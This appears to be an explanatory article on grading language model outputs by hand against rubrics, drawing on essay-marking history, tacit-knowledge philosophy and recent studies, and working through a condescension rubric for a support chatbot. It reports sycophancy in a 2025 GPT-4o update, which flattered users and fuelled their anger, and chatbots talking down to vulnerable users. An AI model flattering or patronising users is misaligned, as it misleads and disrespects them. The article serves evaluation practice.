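# Human grading of language model outputs against a rubric, and its use for qualities that are hard to put into words

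## What it means to grade model outputs by hand

In human grading, people read a language model's outputs and score the quality of each one against a rubric, a written guide that lists what to judge and describes what each score means. Graders can be experts, such as experienced physicians, or non-experts hired for a few hours. Developers use the scores to compare versions of a model and to check whether a cheaper scoring method gives the right results.

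Human grading has a mixed reputation, sometimes within a single company. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published in January 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, credits human graders with "gold standard quality". Anthropic's developer documentation page *Define success criteria and build evaluations* also rates the quality highly, but calls the method slow and expensive and advises developers to avoid it if possible.

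People who recommend human grading tend to have in mind qualities such as condescension, warmth or good taste. These are hard-to-express qualities, which readers recognise with some agreement but cannot fully define in words. Developers often call such a quality the "vibe" of a reply. Haldar, in *Human evals are outsourced vibe checks*, gives a reason to hesitate before relying on people to score these qualities, even if only people can sense them. He uses "vibe check" to mean a developer trying a few inputs and judging the results by feel, and he considers human grading the same activity outsourced to more people. He advises companies to give their team leads a small set of graded outputs and watch them disagree with the grader and with one another. Such disagreement doesn't prove the grader wrong, but it does mean that a human score needs some support before anyone treats it as a fact about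 the output.

### Why there is no answer key

A program can grade some outputs by itself. If the question is "What is the capital of France?", the program compares the output with "Paris". Anthropic recommends exact checks like this wherever they fit, because they are the fastest and most reliable method.

An answer key works poorly when a question has more than one good answer. A customer asking about a refund could get any of several hundred acceptable replies, and a key that lists only one would mark the rest wrong. This can happen even when a task has a definite outcome. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy, came up with a better solution for the user, and failed the test as written.

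Text-overlap metrics measure how much wording an output shares with a reference answer, without requiring an exact match. ROUGE-L, which developers often use for summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. Dividing the length of this sequence by the length of the output gives the precision $P$, dividing it by the length of the reference gives the recall $R$, and the score is $F = 2PR/(P+R)$. Suppose the reference is "Your refund will arrive within five working days". The output "Your refund will not arrive within five working days" contradicts the reference, but it contains all eight reference words in order and adds only one, so $P = 8/9$, $R = 1$ and $F \approx 0.94$. The output "Expect the money back by next Friday" is a good paraphrase, but it scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

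Newer metrics such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of meaning, which helps with paraphrase. But *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) points out that such metrics may still miss factual correctness and other qualities that matter to a reader. For tone, it is hard to say what the reference should be, because a condescending reply and a respectful one can carry the same information in much the same words.

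Two other methods, model judges and user votes, need no reference. A model judge is a language model that scores outputs in place of a person. Anthropic's documentation uses one to rate the tone of customer-service replies from 1 to 5, and in work at RAND, a research institute, the best model judge did as well as a small pilot group of non-experts at a tiny fraction of the cost. User votes come from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a reply, or from trying two versions on real customers. They are plentiful, but they show whether people liked a reply, which may not be what the developer needs to know. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and fuelled their anger. Some expert testers had said that the update "felt" slightly off, but users in the trial seemed to like it. OpenAI relied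 on the users' response and released the update, then began withdrawing it within days.

### One reply and its score

Suppose a company has an old and a new version of its support assistant, a chatbot that answers customers' questions, and wants to know whether the new one talks down to users. MIT News reported in February 2026 on research in which chatbots sometimes answered vulnerable users in condescending or patronising language. The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, according to NDTV, and the users who fared worse included people with little formal education or weak English. Those models are old now, so the finding is only a reason to check the new assistant.

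Suppose a customer writes that she has reset her password twice, still cannot log in, and would like to know whether the company has locked her account. The new version replies:

> Don't worry, this confuses lots of people! Think of your password as the key to your front door: if it's the wrong key, the door won't open. Let's take it one small step at a time. First, find the "Forgot password" link and click it. Once you've managed that, come back and I'll tell you what to do next.

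The company has given its graders this rubric:

| Score | Does the reply treat the customer as a capable adult? |
|---|---|
| 5 | It starts from what she has shown she knows, and passes no comment on her ability. |
| 4 | As for 5, except for one phrase that some customers might find slightly patronising. |
| 3 | It explains one thing she plainly knows already, or reassures her once when she has not asked for it. |
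| 2 | It does such things more than once, or it sends her back to the beginning after she has said what she tried. |
| 1 | It states or implies that she is slow, careless or unable to cope. |

ASCD, an association for educators, lists three parts of a rubric, and this one has all three: a criterion, meaning one thing to judge (respect for the customer's competence), a scale, and a description of each point on the scale. The descriptions matter most, because without them a scale from "very poor" to "excellent" is only a rating scale, and each grader has to decide alone what "poor" looks like.

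A grader reads the customer's message first, because whether an explanation is insulting depends on what she already knows. Then he reads the reply straight through. He winces at the mention of the front-door key and goes back to find out why. The customer has reset a password twice, so she knows what one is, and she did not ask for reassurance. He also notices that the reply omits whether the account is locked. That is a serious fault, perhaps the worst one, but it belongs to a different criterion, so he leaves it out of this score.

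He then compares the reply with the table. The analogy alone would fit a 3, but the reply also gives the customer reassurance she didn't ask for and sends her back to a step she has already tried, so a 2 fits better. He considers a 1 because of "Once you've managed that", but decides the phrase is clumsy rather than contemptuous and records a 2 with a line explaining his choice. A second grader might give a 1, thinking "one small step at a time" implies that she cannot cope, and the table doesn't show which grader is right.

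The company can also learn almost nothing about the new version from one score. It needs to have many replies from each version scored and compare the two sets of scores. It could instead use pairwise comparison, in which graders see an old and a new reply together and choose the more condescending one.

The table covers a single criterion. With an analytic rubric, the grader scores each of several criteria separately, so the password reply might get 2 for respect, 1 for answering the question and 4 for warmth. With a holistic rubric, he weighs everything together and gives one overall score. This is quicker, but if the reply gets a 2, the company cannot tell whether to fix the tone or the content. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds an even finer-grained kind, the atomic rubric, which breaks quality into yes-or-no questions, such as whether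 the reply explains something the customer has shown she knows. The paper treats holistic scoring more as a precursor of rubrics than as a full rubric, and concentrates on the finer-grained kinds. That may set holistic scoring aside too quickly for a quality that nobody can fully define, because splitting such a quality into parts presupposes that someone knows the parts.

### Marking school essays

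School examiners argued over the same point long before language models existed. *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985* (Haswell and Elliot, 2019) traces the history from a single reader who marked each essay by a private standard. By the early twentieth century, some schools were placing each essay within a set of samples arranged from best to worst. Those samples are forerunners of the anchor example, a real output shown to graders to illustrate a given score. Other schools had teachers score each essay on a checklist of criteria. In 1940 the English county of Devon instead had four teachers quickly read each of some 2,500 children's essays and score it by general impression, and the examiners averaged the four scores. Stephen Wiseman, who later ran the system, defended it in 1949. He reported that when he marked by separate criteria, the essay that was obviously the best often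 did not get the highest score.

Grades based on general impressions can vary widely between readers. *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) measured this disagreement by having 53 distinguished readers, from English teachers to lawyers and business executives, grade 300 papers by college freshmen. The study deliberately let the readers use their own standards. On a nine-grade scale, 94% of the papers received at least seven different grades. The median correlation between two readers was .31, where 1 would mean that their grades rose and fell in perfect step and 0 that they had no such relation. The readers shared a core of agreement about general merit, and five "schools of thought" accounted for most of the systematic differences, but more than half of the variation was random or peculiar to individual readers.

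The method that dominated American essay scoring for decades used scoring guides, anchor essays and thorough training to reduce disagreement between graders. If two scores for an essay were still too far apart, the examiners adjusted the result, perhaps after a senior reader had looked at it. People who grade language model outputs now use many of the same methods.

### Agreeing and being right

This kind of training aims to improve reliability, which is how closely repeated or independent gradings agree. Reliability is separate from validity, which is how well the scores measure the intended quality.

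Suppose the support company trains three graders, and the trainer keeps praising replies that open with sympathy. The graders learn to look for sympathetic phrases, and all three consistently give "I completely understand how confusing this must be for you!" a 5 for respect. Their scores are almost perfectly reliable but wrong, because customers find that line the most patronising thing the assistant writes. Training thirty more graders in the same way would only make the wrong score more precise. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that when graders all read the same distorted material, they are agreeing on the distortion.

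In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators relied on features that were easy to see, such as an answer's length and number of references, and merged several criteria into a few broad impressions.

Reliability still matters, since scores that vary at random cannot measure anything, but how much it proves depends on the kind of consistency measured. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), which used models as raters, each rater's scores for different symptoms were consistent with one another. Yet this consistency had almost no correlation (0.02) with how well the scores separated people with and without depression, since a rater can be consistent by applying the same mistaken impression to every symptom. Agreement between differently worded versions of the same rating task correlated much more strongly with how well the scores separated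 the two groups (0.71).

The support company therefore cannot rely only on statistics such as kappa, which measures how much graders agree beyond what chance would produce. It also needs evidence from outside the panel, most obviously from customers, some of whom could say whether they felt talked down to.

### Current practice in health care

*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) describes in unusual detail how researchers use the method. It reviews 71 studies, selected from 4,347 records, in which people judged a model's answers. Of these, 26 were on clinical work and 45 on public health. "Reliability" here means the trustworthiness of the model's answers, not agreement between gradings. The studies date from 2023 to July 2025 and all but one tested ChatGPT, so the review is better evidence of how people grade than of how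 current models perform.

Yang and colleagues sorted what the graders scored into six qualities: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency. Factual correctness was the most common specific concern, assessed in 45 of the 71 studies, while 27 assessed understandability and 12 assessed potential for harm. The most common format was a five-point scale, used in 24 studies. Researchers wrote rubrics for their own purposes in 23 studies, and Yang and colleagues classed only two studies as using standardised, validated instruments.

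Summing the review's counts shows that at least 47 of the 71 studies had five graders or fewer, and 22 of those had only one or two. Most panels consisted of clinicians from a single specialty. A study with one grader can't separate that grader's taste from the quality of the answer, and adding a second grader doesn't make this much easier.

The studies most often reported the graders' subjectivity as a limitation. Clinical studies next mentioned having too few graders, while public health studies more often mentioned a narrow choice of graders and a lack of standard measures. In some studies, graders interpreted the same criterion differently or had trouble telling neighbouring scores apart. The names of criteria also varied in meaning between studies. "Usefulness", for example, could mean relevance, completeness or clarity, and five studies did not define their criteria.

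Qualities that are hard to put into words barely appear in this record. None of the six qualities is really of that kind, and graders can check accuracy, the most common, against a clinical guideline. Empathy did come up, but Yang and colleagues object that clinicians scored it and comprehensibility, although both concern how an answer comes across to a patient. They consider this mismatch a threat to both the consistency and the validity of the scores.

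## Deciding whether a quality needs human graders

The health-care studies mostly measured qualities like accuracy, so they can't show whether qualities that are hard to put into words need human graders. The usual argument that such qualities do need them comes from philosophy and from research on marking students' work. It starts from the fact that people recognise many things they cannot describe.

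### Recognising what one cannot describe

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to the philosophy of science, built a theory of knowledge on this fact. His slogan was "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit knowledge* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, notes that Polanyi himself found it hard to say exactly what this means. It suggests treating knowledge as tacit if nobody can put it into words. Whether knowledge is tacit then depends on what counts as putting it into words.

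Faces are the standard example of something people can recognize but not fully describe. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, observed that any description of a friend's face would fit millions of strangers, yet people recognize the friend at a glance. British police at the time kept 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but even that likeness was only one clue among others.

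Polanyi's explanation is that people know a whole by relying on details they are not attending to. A customer who reads the reply about her password attends to the attitude behind it, which she senses from the wording, order and length without thinking about them. If she inspects one of these details, it no longer looks the same. Polanyi's example is that the word "table" loses its meaning if you say it twenty times while concentrating on the movement of your lips. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* he credits Gestalt psychology, the study of how people perceive wholes, with showing that parts look different inside a whole than they do alone. "Don't worry" is a kind thing to say, but in the password reply it helps to make the customer feel stupid. A grader using a list of forbidden phrases would therefore reject many decent replies.

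Polanyi allowed that analyzing a face feature by feature deepens one's understanding of it, provided one then looks at the whole again. Some of his evidence concerns things that people could describe after a little help. In one type of experiment, psychologists gave people an electric shock after showing them certain nonsense syllables. The subjects came to expect the shock at the right moments, but named the wrong syllables when questioned. Once someone had identified the syllables, the subjects could easily observe them. In another experiment, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight to feel. People may therefore be unable to describe a detail because nobody has pointed it out yet, or because nobody could perceive it unaided. The argument for human graders is much weaker in the first case.

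### Why lists of criteria miss things

Polanyi's idea raises a practical problem for marking. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that a marker who applies a fixed list of criteria without mistakes can still give an essay or a design the wrong grade.

Sadler describes several anomalies that university teachers recognised in their own marking. They judge some work "brilliant" although it does not excel on every criterion, so adding up the scores cannot give it the top grade. Other work does well on every criterion and still seems mediocre. Markers often adjust the criterion scores until the total gives the grade they believe in, and they are reluctant to discuss this with students or colleagues. Sometimes reading the work brings to mind a criterion that the list lacks, which resembles what people who grade language models call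 criteria drift. The marker is not allowed to use the new criterion, because the university has promised students that only the published ones count.

Every rubric includes only some of the possible criteria. Essay rubrics commonly contain 6 to 12, whereas Sadler once collected more than 50 from published lists and had still not found them all. Criteria also overlap, so a marker who has scored the first few may have nothing left to assess under the rest. Adding up scores lets a strength on one criterion cancel a weakness on another, and it ignores combinations of criteria. Six criteria form 15 pairs and more than 40 larger groups, any of which might matter. For example, a joke and a correction may each be welcome in a support reply, but a joke attached to a correction can sound like mockery.

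Sadler proposes a demanding test of whether a list of criteria is good enough. The list passes only if nobody can find, or deliberately create, work that is plainly outstanding but doesn't excel on all the criteria, or work that is strong on all of them but plainly not of high quality.

But Sadler's case rests only on conversations with academics and on theory. He doesn't count how often the anomalies occur, and he assumes that each piece of work has a "true" grade which an overall impression can approach. He admits that markers who grade by overall impression tire, carry over their reaction from the previous essay, and grow more lenient or severe as they go. The 53 readers whom Diederich and colleagues left to their own standards disagreed greatly. Sadler gives good reason to think that a list of criteria can leave out something real, but a marker who ignores the list may also miss it.

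### Three ways of being hard to describe

The same paper has a useful passage on "intangible" criteria, which brings together several rather different situations.

Some qualities are hard to describe only because nobody has described them yet. A support team might dislike a new assistant's replies for weeks before someone notices that they keep repeating the customer's question in simpler words. Once the team has named this habit, anyone can look for it, and a program could probably find many of the cases. The team may therefore not need human graders to score the habit, even though it needed people to notice it.

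Other qualities have good names, but examples convey them better than definitions do. A grader who is unsure what warmth means would learn more from ten real replies, some warm and some merely gushing, than from the definition "shows genuine care for the customer." Sadler mentions examples and metaphors as ways to convey such a quality, and his earlier paper, *Formative Assessment and Design of Instructional Systems*, argues that students learn to judge quality through direct experience of judging it.

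Sadler thinks that some qualities are impossible to put into words even in principle, and that people can pass them on only by sharing experiences in an atmosphere of trust. He offers no way to identify them. A grader who says "I can't explain it, it's just off" might have found such a quality, or one that a colleague could quickly describe, and the only way to find out is to try describing it.

### What a rubric can do without a definition

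One objection to grading an indescribable quality with a rubric is that a rubric is made of words, so it cannot describe the quality either.

Polanyi's account of teaching gives a partial answer. He argues that definitions of things in the world must eventually rest on pointing at instances, and that the learner has to use her own intelligence to work out what is meant. A medical student, for example, can't use a textbook's list of symptoms until she has learned to apply it at the bedside. The support company's rubric works the same way. It doesn't define treating a customer as a capable adult, but relies on graders who already know how it feels to be talked down to. Its wording directs their attention to that feeling, keeps other faults out of the score and helps them separate a 2 from a 3. Anchor examples point to the quality more directly.

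If each grader works out what a quality such as condescension means from a few words and examples, two graders can reach different definitions. The company has to compare their scores to discover this, because rereading the rubric won't reveal it. A few words and examples might also be enough for a model judge, since language models have read an enormous amount of human writing, including a great deal of condescension. The difficulty of describing a quality is therefore not enough to show that it needs human graders, and a company needs separate evidence for that.

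### How much written criteria leave out

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest study of the question, with 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements of them. The texts come from seven fields: mathematics, coding, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. The researchers collected choices that people had already made, rather than asking anyone for new grades, and turned them into 42 prediction tasks. These choices included whether a conference accepted a paper, which stories an editor picked, and how many votes a joke received.

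For each task, they compared three ways of predicting which texts people had preferred:

- Programs checked features that code can measure, such as whether a software change makes a failing test pass.
- Written criteria, which a model judge applied to each text, joined the programs. For stories, one criterion was whether the rhythm holds up when someone reads the text aloud.
- A "full" model learned directly from the texts and the human choices, so that nobody had to state the reasons for a preference.

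The score for each method is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The share of the predictable preference that written criteria capture is then

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

On r/WritingPrompts, a forum where people post short stories and readers vote on them, the programs reached 0.609, the programs and written criteria together reached 0.665, and the full model reached 0.792. The programs and criteria together therefore achieved $0.165/0.292$, or about 57%, of the full model's gain over a 0.5 baseline. Spangher and colleagues call the remaining 43% the articulability gap, the preference that a model can learn from people's choices but that the written criteria don't reproduce.

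They found such gaps in every field. The full comparison covers 28 of the 42 tasks, and the averages below come from the 19 for which the researchers had local copies of the texts.

| Field | Average share of predictable preference that written criteria missed |
|---|---|
| Academic peer review | 39% |
| Creative writing | 39% |
| Humour | 15% |
| Code | 14% |
| Public comments on US government rules | 14% |
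| Mathematics | 12% |
| Press releases | 11% |

Written criteria handle humour about as well as they handle code, although a program can't check most of those criteria. The paper's appendix gives a median of 85% of preference as articulable for humour, while programs alone capture only 30%. The introduction is confusing on this point because it groups humour with creative writing and peer review, where only 61–85% of preference is articulable, and then calls humour "highly articulable". Both descriptions fit, since humour is at the top of that range.

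The jokes also show how loosely the paper uses the word "articulable". One of the best criteria for predicting votes was how shareable a joke is. That criterion is stated in words, but it does not explain what makes a joke shareable. The model judge must already have some sense of this, as the support company's graders must when they use its rubric. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that whether a quality is articulable depends on who is reading the description.

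### Could the gaps be an accident?

An apparent gap might only mean that the researchers overlooked some good criteria. They used four automatic methods to search for them. On the story task, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve was levelling off at about 0.668. To estimate what they had missed, they borrowed capture-recapture, a technique that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If the last round of searching raised the score by $G$, and a fraction $\mu$ of that round's proposals were new, then the value still undiscovered is at most about

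$$G \times \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

provided that the search tends to find the most valuable criteria first. Suppose the last round added 0.004 and 60% of its proposals were new. The limit would be 0.006, far too little to close a gap of 0.127. A rare but very valuable criterion could still escape the search, but on the story task it would have to be worth at least 22 times as much as the best round of discovery.

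Better wording and better judges did not close the gaps either. Optimising the wording of the criteria added at most 0.05 on any task, and Spangher and colleagues estimate that an ideal judge would add at most 0.031. Combining the criterion scores with more flexible statistical models did not help.

The full model's higher score could also have come from features that predict votes but have nothing to do with quality, such as the time of day someone posted a story. After the researchers controlled for 70 such features, its score on the story task fell towards 0.73, still well above 0.668. The gaps also remained when they tried separate criteria for different subfields and when they compared texts from before and after the base model's original training.

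These checks succeed more on some tasks than on others. On four tasks, including choosing papers for conference spotlights, the estimate of undiscovered criteria is large enough to account for the whole gap. On paper acceptance, most of the full model's advantage overlaps with features unrelated to quality, and Spangher and colleagues do not treat that gap as settled. Spotlight selection and paper acceptance are two of the three peer-review tasks behind the 39% in the table. The strongest evidence comes from votes on stories and citations of papers, which both measure popularity.

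Across the tasks, gaps tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision (a correlation of 0.46). Expert selections had the smallest gaps and community votes the largest. In fiction, the written criteria lost nothing on editors' best-of lists, although no method predicted those lists well. This matters for a company with a small panel of graders, because a judgement that three trained graders make about condescension may well be easier to put into words than the taste of a whole forum.

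Two annotators read 50 texts per task that scored high with the full model but not on the criteria, and tried to say what was special about them. They often mentioned clear writing, a twist or a novel idea, but struggled to describe these properties further. This is what one would expect of qualities that examples convey better than definitions.

### What follows for human graders

Within groups of competing texts, such as several answers to one question, Spangher and colleagues compared the criteria's top-ranked text with the full model's. When the two differed on paper citations, people had favoured the full model's top-ranked paper 4.4 times as often as the criteria's. For stories, the ratio was 1.5. On stories written by language models, the criteria gave higher scores for escalating plots, payoffs and dialogue, while the full model gave higher scores for rhythm, subtext and voice. Training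 a model to score well on a story rubric might therefore produce busier plots and duller prose, though the researchers had no human judgements of those generated stories and did not run the training.

Spangher and colleagues advise developers to measure the gap where possible. Written instructions and rubrics are probably enough if the gap is small. If it is large, developers should be cautious, and if learning from examples also fails, they should consider leaving the judgement to people. Spangher and colleagues call this last recommendation speculative. They give the example of writing a genuine love letter, taken from the sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch, as a task that might always need people. What makes such a letter genuine changes as people revise their expectations, so any fixed rule goes out of date.

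The experiment does not show that people with a rubric would do better than a machine, because no person in it graded with one. Model judges applied all the written criteria, most of which came from other models or existing lists, and no expert wrote a rubric for the study. A fairly small language model captured part of what those criteria missed. The full model needed human judgements to learn from, but it could then predict people's choices on texts it had not seen. It also needed a lot of data. Its performance was still improving as the training set grew to 76,867 stories, and few companies will ever collect that many gradings of a quality such as condescension.

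The paper also mentions earlier research in which food-safety inspectors disagreed 60% of the time when they applied the same written code to identical conditions. Reviewing one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. If graders of a hard-to-express quality are like those inspectors, having them discuss their scores will help more than lengthening the rubric.

### Naming a vibe automatically

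Language models can easily name some qualities that people find hard to name. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) built a system in *VibeCheck* that compares the outputs of two models and lists the traits on which they differ. They define a vibe as an axis along which people can perceive a difference between two texts, such as from formal to friendly.

The system first shows GPT-4o small batches of paired outputs and has it propose axes. Two cheaper models then judge which output in each pair is higher on each axis, once in each order. If a judge's answer changes with the order, the system records a tie for that judge. It discards an axis if the judges barely agree (a kappa below 0.2) or if the axis hardly separates the two models being compared. Then it looks for new axes in the pairs whose outputs it still cannot tell apart.

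Dunlap and colleagues checked VibeCheck's results against a study in which 200 people had described how ChatGPT's answers differed from those of human experts. VibeCheck found most of these differences but missed two, that ChatGPT may make up facts and that it sticks strictly to the question while people go off topic.

They then applied the system to votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous answers. Using the traits, a simple statistical model could identify which answer came from Llama 3 and which from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus about 80% of the time. Users tended to prefer answers with humour, more formatting and less commentary on ethics.

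The discovered traits were much less successful at predicting the preferences themselves, matching users' choices with 59–60% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. A list of ten generic traits that GPT-4o wrote without studying the answers reached 61%. The discovered traits did better than the generic list on writing tasks and worse on science and coding. The paper reports much higher accuracy elsewhere, including 89% for image captions, but those "preferences" came from other language models, so the figures are weak evidence about people's preferences.

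VibeCheck is good at finding words for differences that nobody has described yet, which removes one reason for hiring graders. But it doesn't show which differences matter to a company. It's also unclear what explains the votes that its traits failed to predict. Some may reflect a quality that resists description, and others may be careless clicks or a preference for the factually correct answer. Spangher and colleagues trained a full model partly to investigate this question, and VibeCheck has no equivalent. VibeCheck also produces different traits on different runs, so one run can't be relied on for a complete list.

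### The GPT-4o update

The best-known example in favor of trusting people over metrics is the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering. OpenAI relied on users' reactions even though its testers were uneasy, and it has explained fairly clearly how it made that decision.

Before a release, OpenAI's internal experts talk to the new model in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks". They know the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, but they also use their own taste. This time, some of them worried about a change in the model's tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy.

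OpenAI's automated evaluations, however, generally looked good, and so did the A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. It had also changed the training to reward the model for thumbs-up ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, so users in the test were partly approving of the sycophancy itself.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

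Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, thinks the mistake was a natural one. He estimates that a company has hundreds of signals to check before a release. AI researchers are used to improving whatever they can measure, and with that many signals they can easily assume they have measured everything important. A tester's feeling that a model is weird is hard to defend, and testers may start to doubt it themselves.

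OpenAI later said the release was the wrong decision and changed its rules so that behaviour problems, including problems with personality, can block a launch even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add evaluations for sycophancy, and let some users try new versions early and give feedback.

The testers deserve credit for noticing something nobody had asked them to look for, but they were not grading against a rubric. They might have missed it if they had been using one that covered only accuracy and helpfulness. Sycophancy can also be put into words. The Model Spec already discouraged it, and OpenAI could plan an evaluation for it as soon as the company knew what had gone wrong. The case supports having people read outputs freely before a release, but gives little support to the idea that only people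 can score sycophancy once someone has named it.

### How often would such a warning be right?

The story is also only one case, remembered because the testers turned out to be right. OpenAI's account doesn't include how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that then caused no trouble, and without that number we can't tell how reliable their warnings are.

Suppose that 10% of updates are flawed, and that testers flag 80% of the flawed ones and 20% of the sound ones. These figures are invented, but they describe rather good testers. Out of 100 updates:

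| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Only 8 of the 26 flagged updates, about 31%, are flawed. Most warnings are false alarms because sound updates are much more common, so the small percentage flagged by mistake still outnumbers the flawed ones. The share of correct warnings depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If testers flagged only 5% of sound updates, 64% of their warnings would be right. If they flagged half of them, only 15% would be.

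A warning that is right 31% of the time is still useful. A flagged update is three times as likely to be flawed as the average update, and an unflagged one has less than a 3% chance of being flawed. With these numbers, blocking every flagged update prevents 8 bad releases and needlessly delays 18 good ones, so blocking is worthwhile if a bad release does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a needless delay. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, blocking is probably an easy choice. A small company might prefer to investigate each warning for a day or two.

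A company can estimate its false-alarm rate only if it records every warning, including those it ignores, and follows up on what happened. OpenAI's new rule makes this harder in one way, because a blocked update never reaches the public, so someone has to examine it closely enough to find out whether it would have caused trouble.

### A short test

A company can get a rough answer for its own case in a few days. For the support assistant and condescension, it could go like this:

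1. Show at least three people the same thirty pairs of replies, and have each person decide alone which reply in each pair is more condescending. If they agree no more often than they would by guessing, hiring graders is premature. The team should first work out what it means by the word.
2. If they do agree, ask for their reasons and write these up as criteria. Then apply Sadler's test by looking for a reply that satisfies every criterion but still talks down to the customer, and for one that breaks a criterion and is fine. Have a model judge apply the criteria to new pairs that people have also judged. If it makes the same choices as they do, the company does not need people for routine scoring, though it should keep checking samples.
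3. If the model's choices differ, add anchor examples and try again, both with the model and with people who have not seen the earlier pairs. If the examples help only the people, use human graders. If they help both, cost can decide.
4. If neither words nor examples help newcomers, but the original people still agree with one another on new pairs, ask those people for overall judgements and don't force them to score separate criteria. Keep the results, since a model might learn from them once there are many thousands.
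5. Whichever method does the scoring, have a few people talk to each new version before its release with no rubric in front of them, and keep a record of anything that bothers them.

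## Writing a rubric for a quality that cannot be fully defined

If people agree about which replies are condescending and a model judge cannot yet match them, the support company needs a rubric. It works better to read replies before defining condescension, because people who start by meeting to define it will remember two or three irritating replies and write rules against those.

### From piles to a first draft

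Three members of the support team take sixty replies, half from each version of the assistant, and remove anything that shows which version wrote them. Forty are drawn at random to include plenty of ordinary replies, and twenty come from conversations in which the customer complained. Each person reads every reply together with the customer's message and sorts it into one of three piles: fine, patronising or unsure. They work alone and give no reasons yet, because if the head of the team gave a reason aloud, the others would probably adopt it.

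They compare their piles and find that they agree on 32 fine replies and 20 patronising ones. They set the other eight aside for later and ask what separates the two piles. Someone notices that 8 of the 20 patronising replies contain "Don't worry", then checks the fine pile and finds the phrase in 12 of 32, nearly the same proportion, so the team drops it. But 14 of the patronising replies explain something the customer has already shown she knows, and only one of the fine replies does, so the team keeps this as a sign of a patronising reply.

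Counting both piles is the important part of this step. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) built a scoring system that compares texts with one another before deriving any criteria. They argue that scoring requires finding both common themes and the features that distinguish one group of scores from the next.

The team's first draft looks like this:

| Score | First draft: is the reply patronising? |
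|---|---|
| 5 | Not at all. |
| 4 | Hardly at all. |
| 3 | It explains something the customer knows, or gives simple steps one at a time. |
| 2 | It does this several times. |
| 1 | It is very patronising throughout. |

They try the draft on twenty new replies and run into problems within an hour. One customer had said he was new to computers and asked the assistant to go slowly. The reply did so, but it scores 3 under the draft, although everyone thinks it is the best of the batch. Another reply congratulates a customer on finding the settings menu. Everyone winces at this, but the draft has no rule for it because it never came up in the first sixty replies. A third reply is only "See our help page", which two people score 5 and the other scores 2 because it is rude. The team decides that rudeness belongs under a different criterion.

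The second draft is the five-point table the grader used to score the password reply. It makes the score depend on what the customer has shown she knows, and it rules out comments on her ability, including congratulations.

### Criteria drift

The team's standard changed during that hour because of what the team read, which is different from applying a fixed standard badly. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They saw it while testing EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, turns each one into automatic checks, and picks the checks that best match the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades.

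Nine people who build products on language models used the tool for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. The outputs came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and written a sentence about each person or thing. Seven participants started from a list of criteria, while the other two first graded five to ten outputs.

Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two of them had required everything the model picked out to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model broke this rule, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another, who had a rule about hashtags, noticed that some outputs listed "#justdoit" while others listed "Nike" without the symbol, and had to decide whether the second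 kind was acceptable. Several people went back and changed earlier grades, and one person twice marked an output as bad to stay consistent, without believing it was bad.

One participant who had begun with criteria regretted it and said "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first". But reading examples first does not remove the problem, as one of the two participants who graded first later drifted in both ways. People need criteria to grade, but they have to grade to find out what their criteria are, so a rubric for a new quality cannot be finished before grading starts. A company should plan for several drafts.

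The study is small, and its task is much more concrete than judging condescension. People whose opinions shift about proper nouns will probably shift more about tone of voice, but nobody in the study graded tone. Shankar and colleagues also suspect that criteria never fully settle, because they depend on the outputs people happen to see, but 40-minute sessions are too short to establish that. A company can reasonably hope for a rubric that stops changing for one assistant and one set of customers, until a new version of the assistant annoys them in a new way.

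The two participants who changed "all" to "most" may have understood the task better, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage. Shankar and colleagues describe the participants as reinterpreting the criteria to fit the model's behaviour, which is consistent with either explanation. The support team can guard against lowering its own standard by asking, for each revision, whether it would apply the new rule to a human employee's reply.

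### How much the sample shapes the rubric

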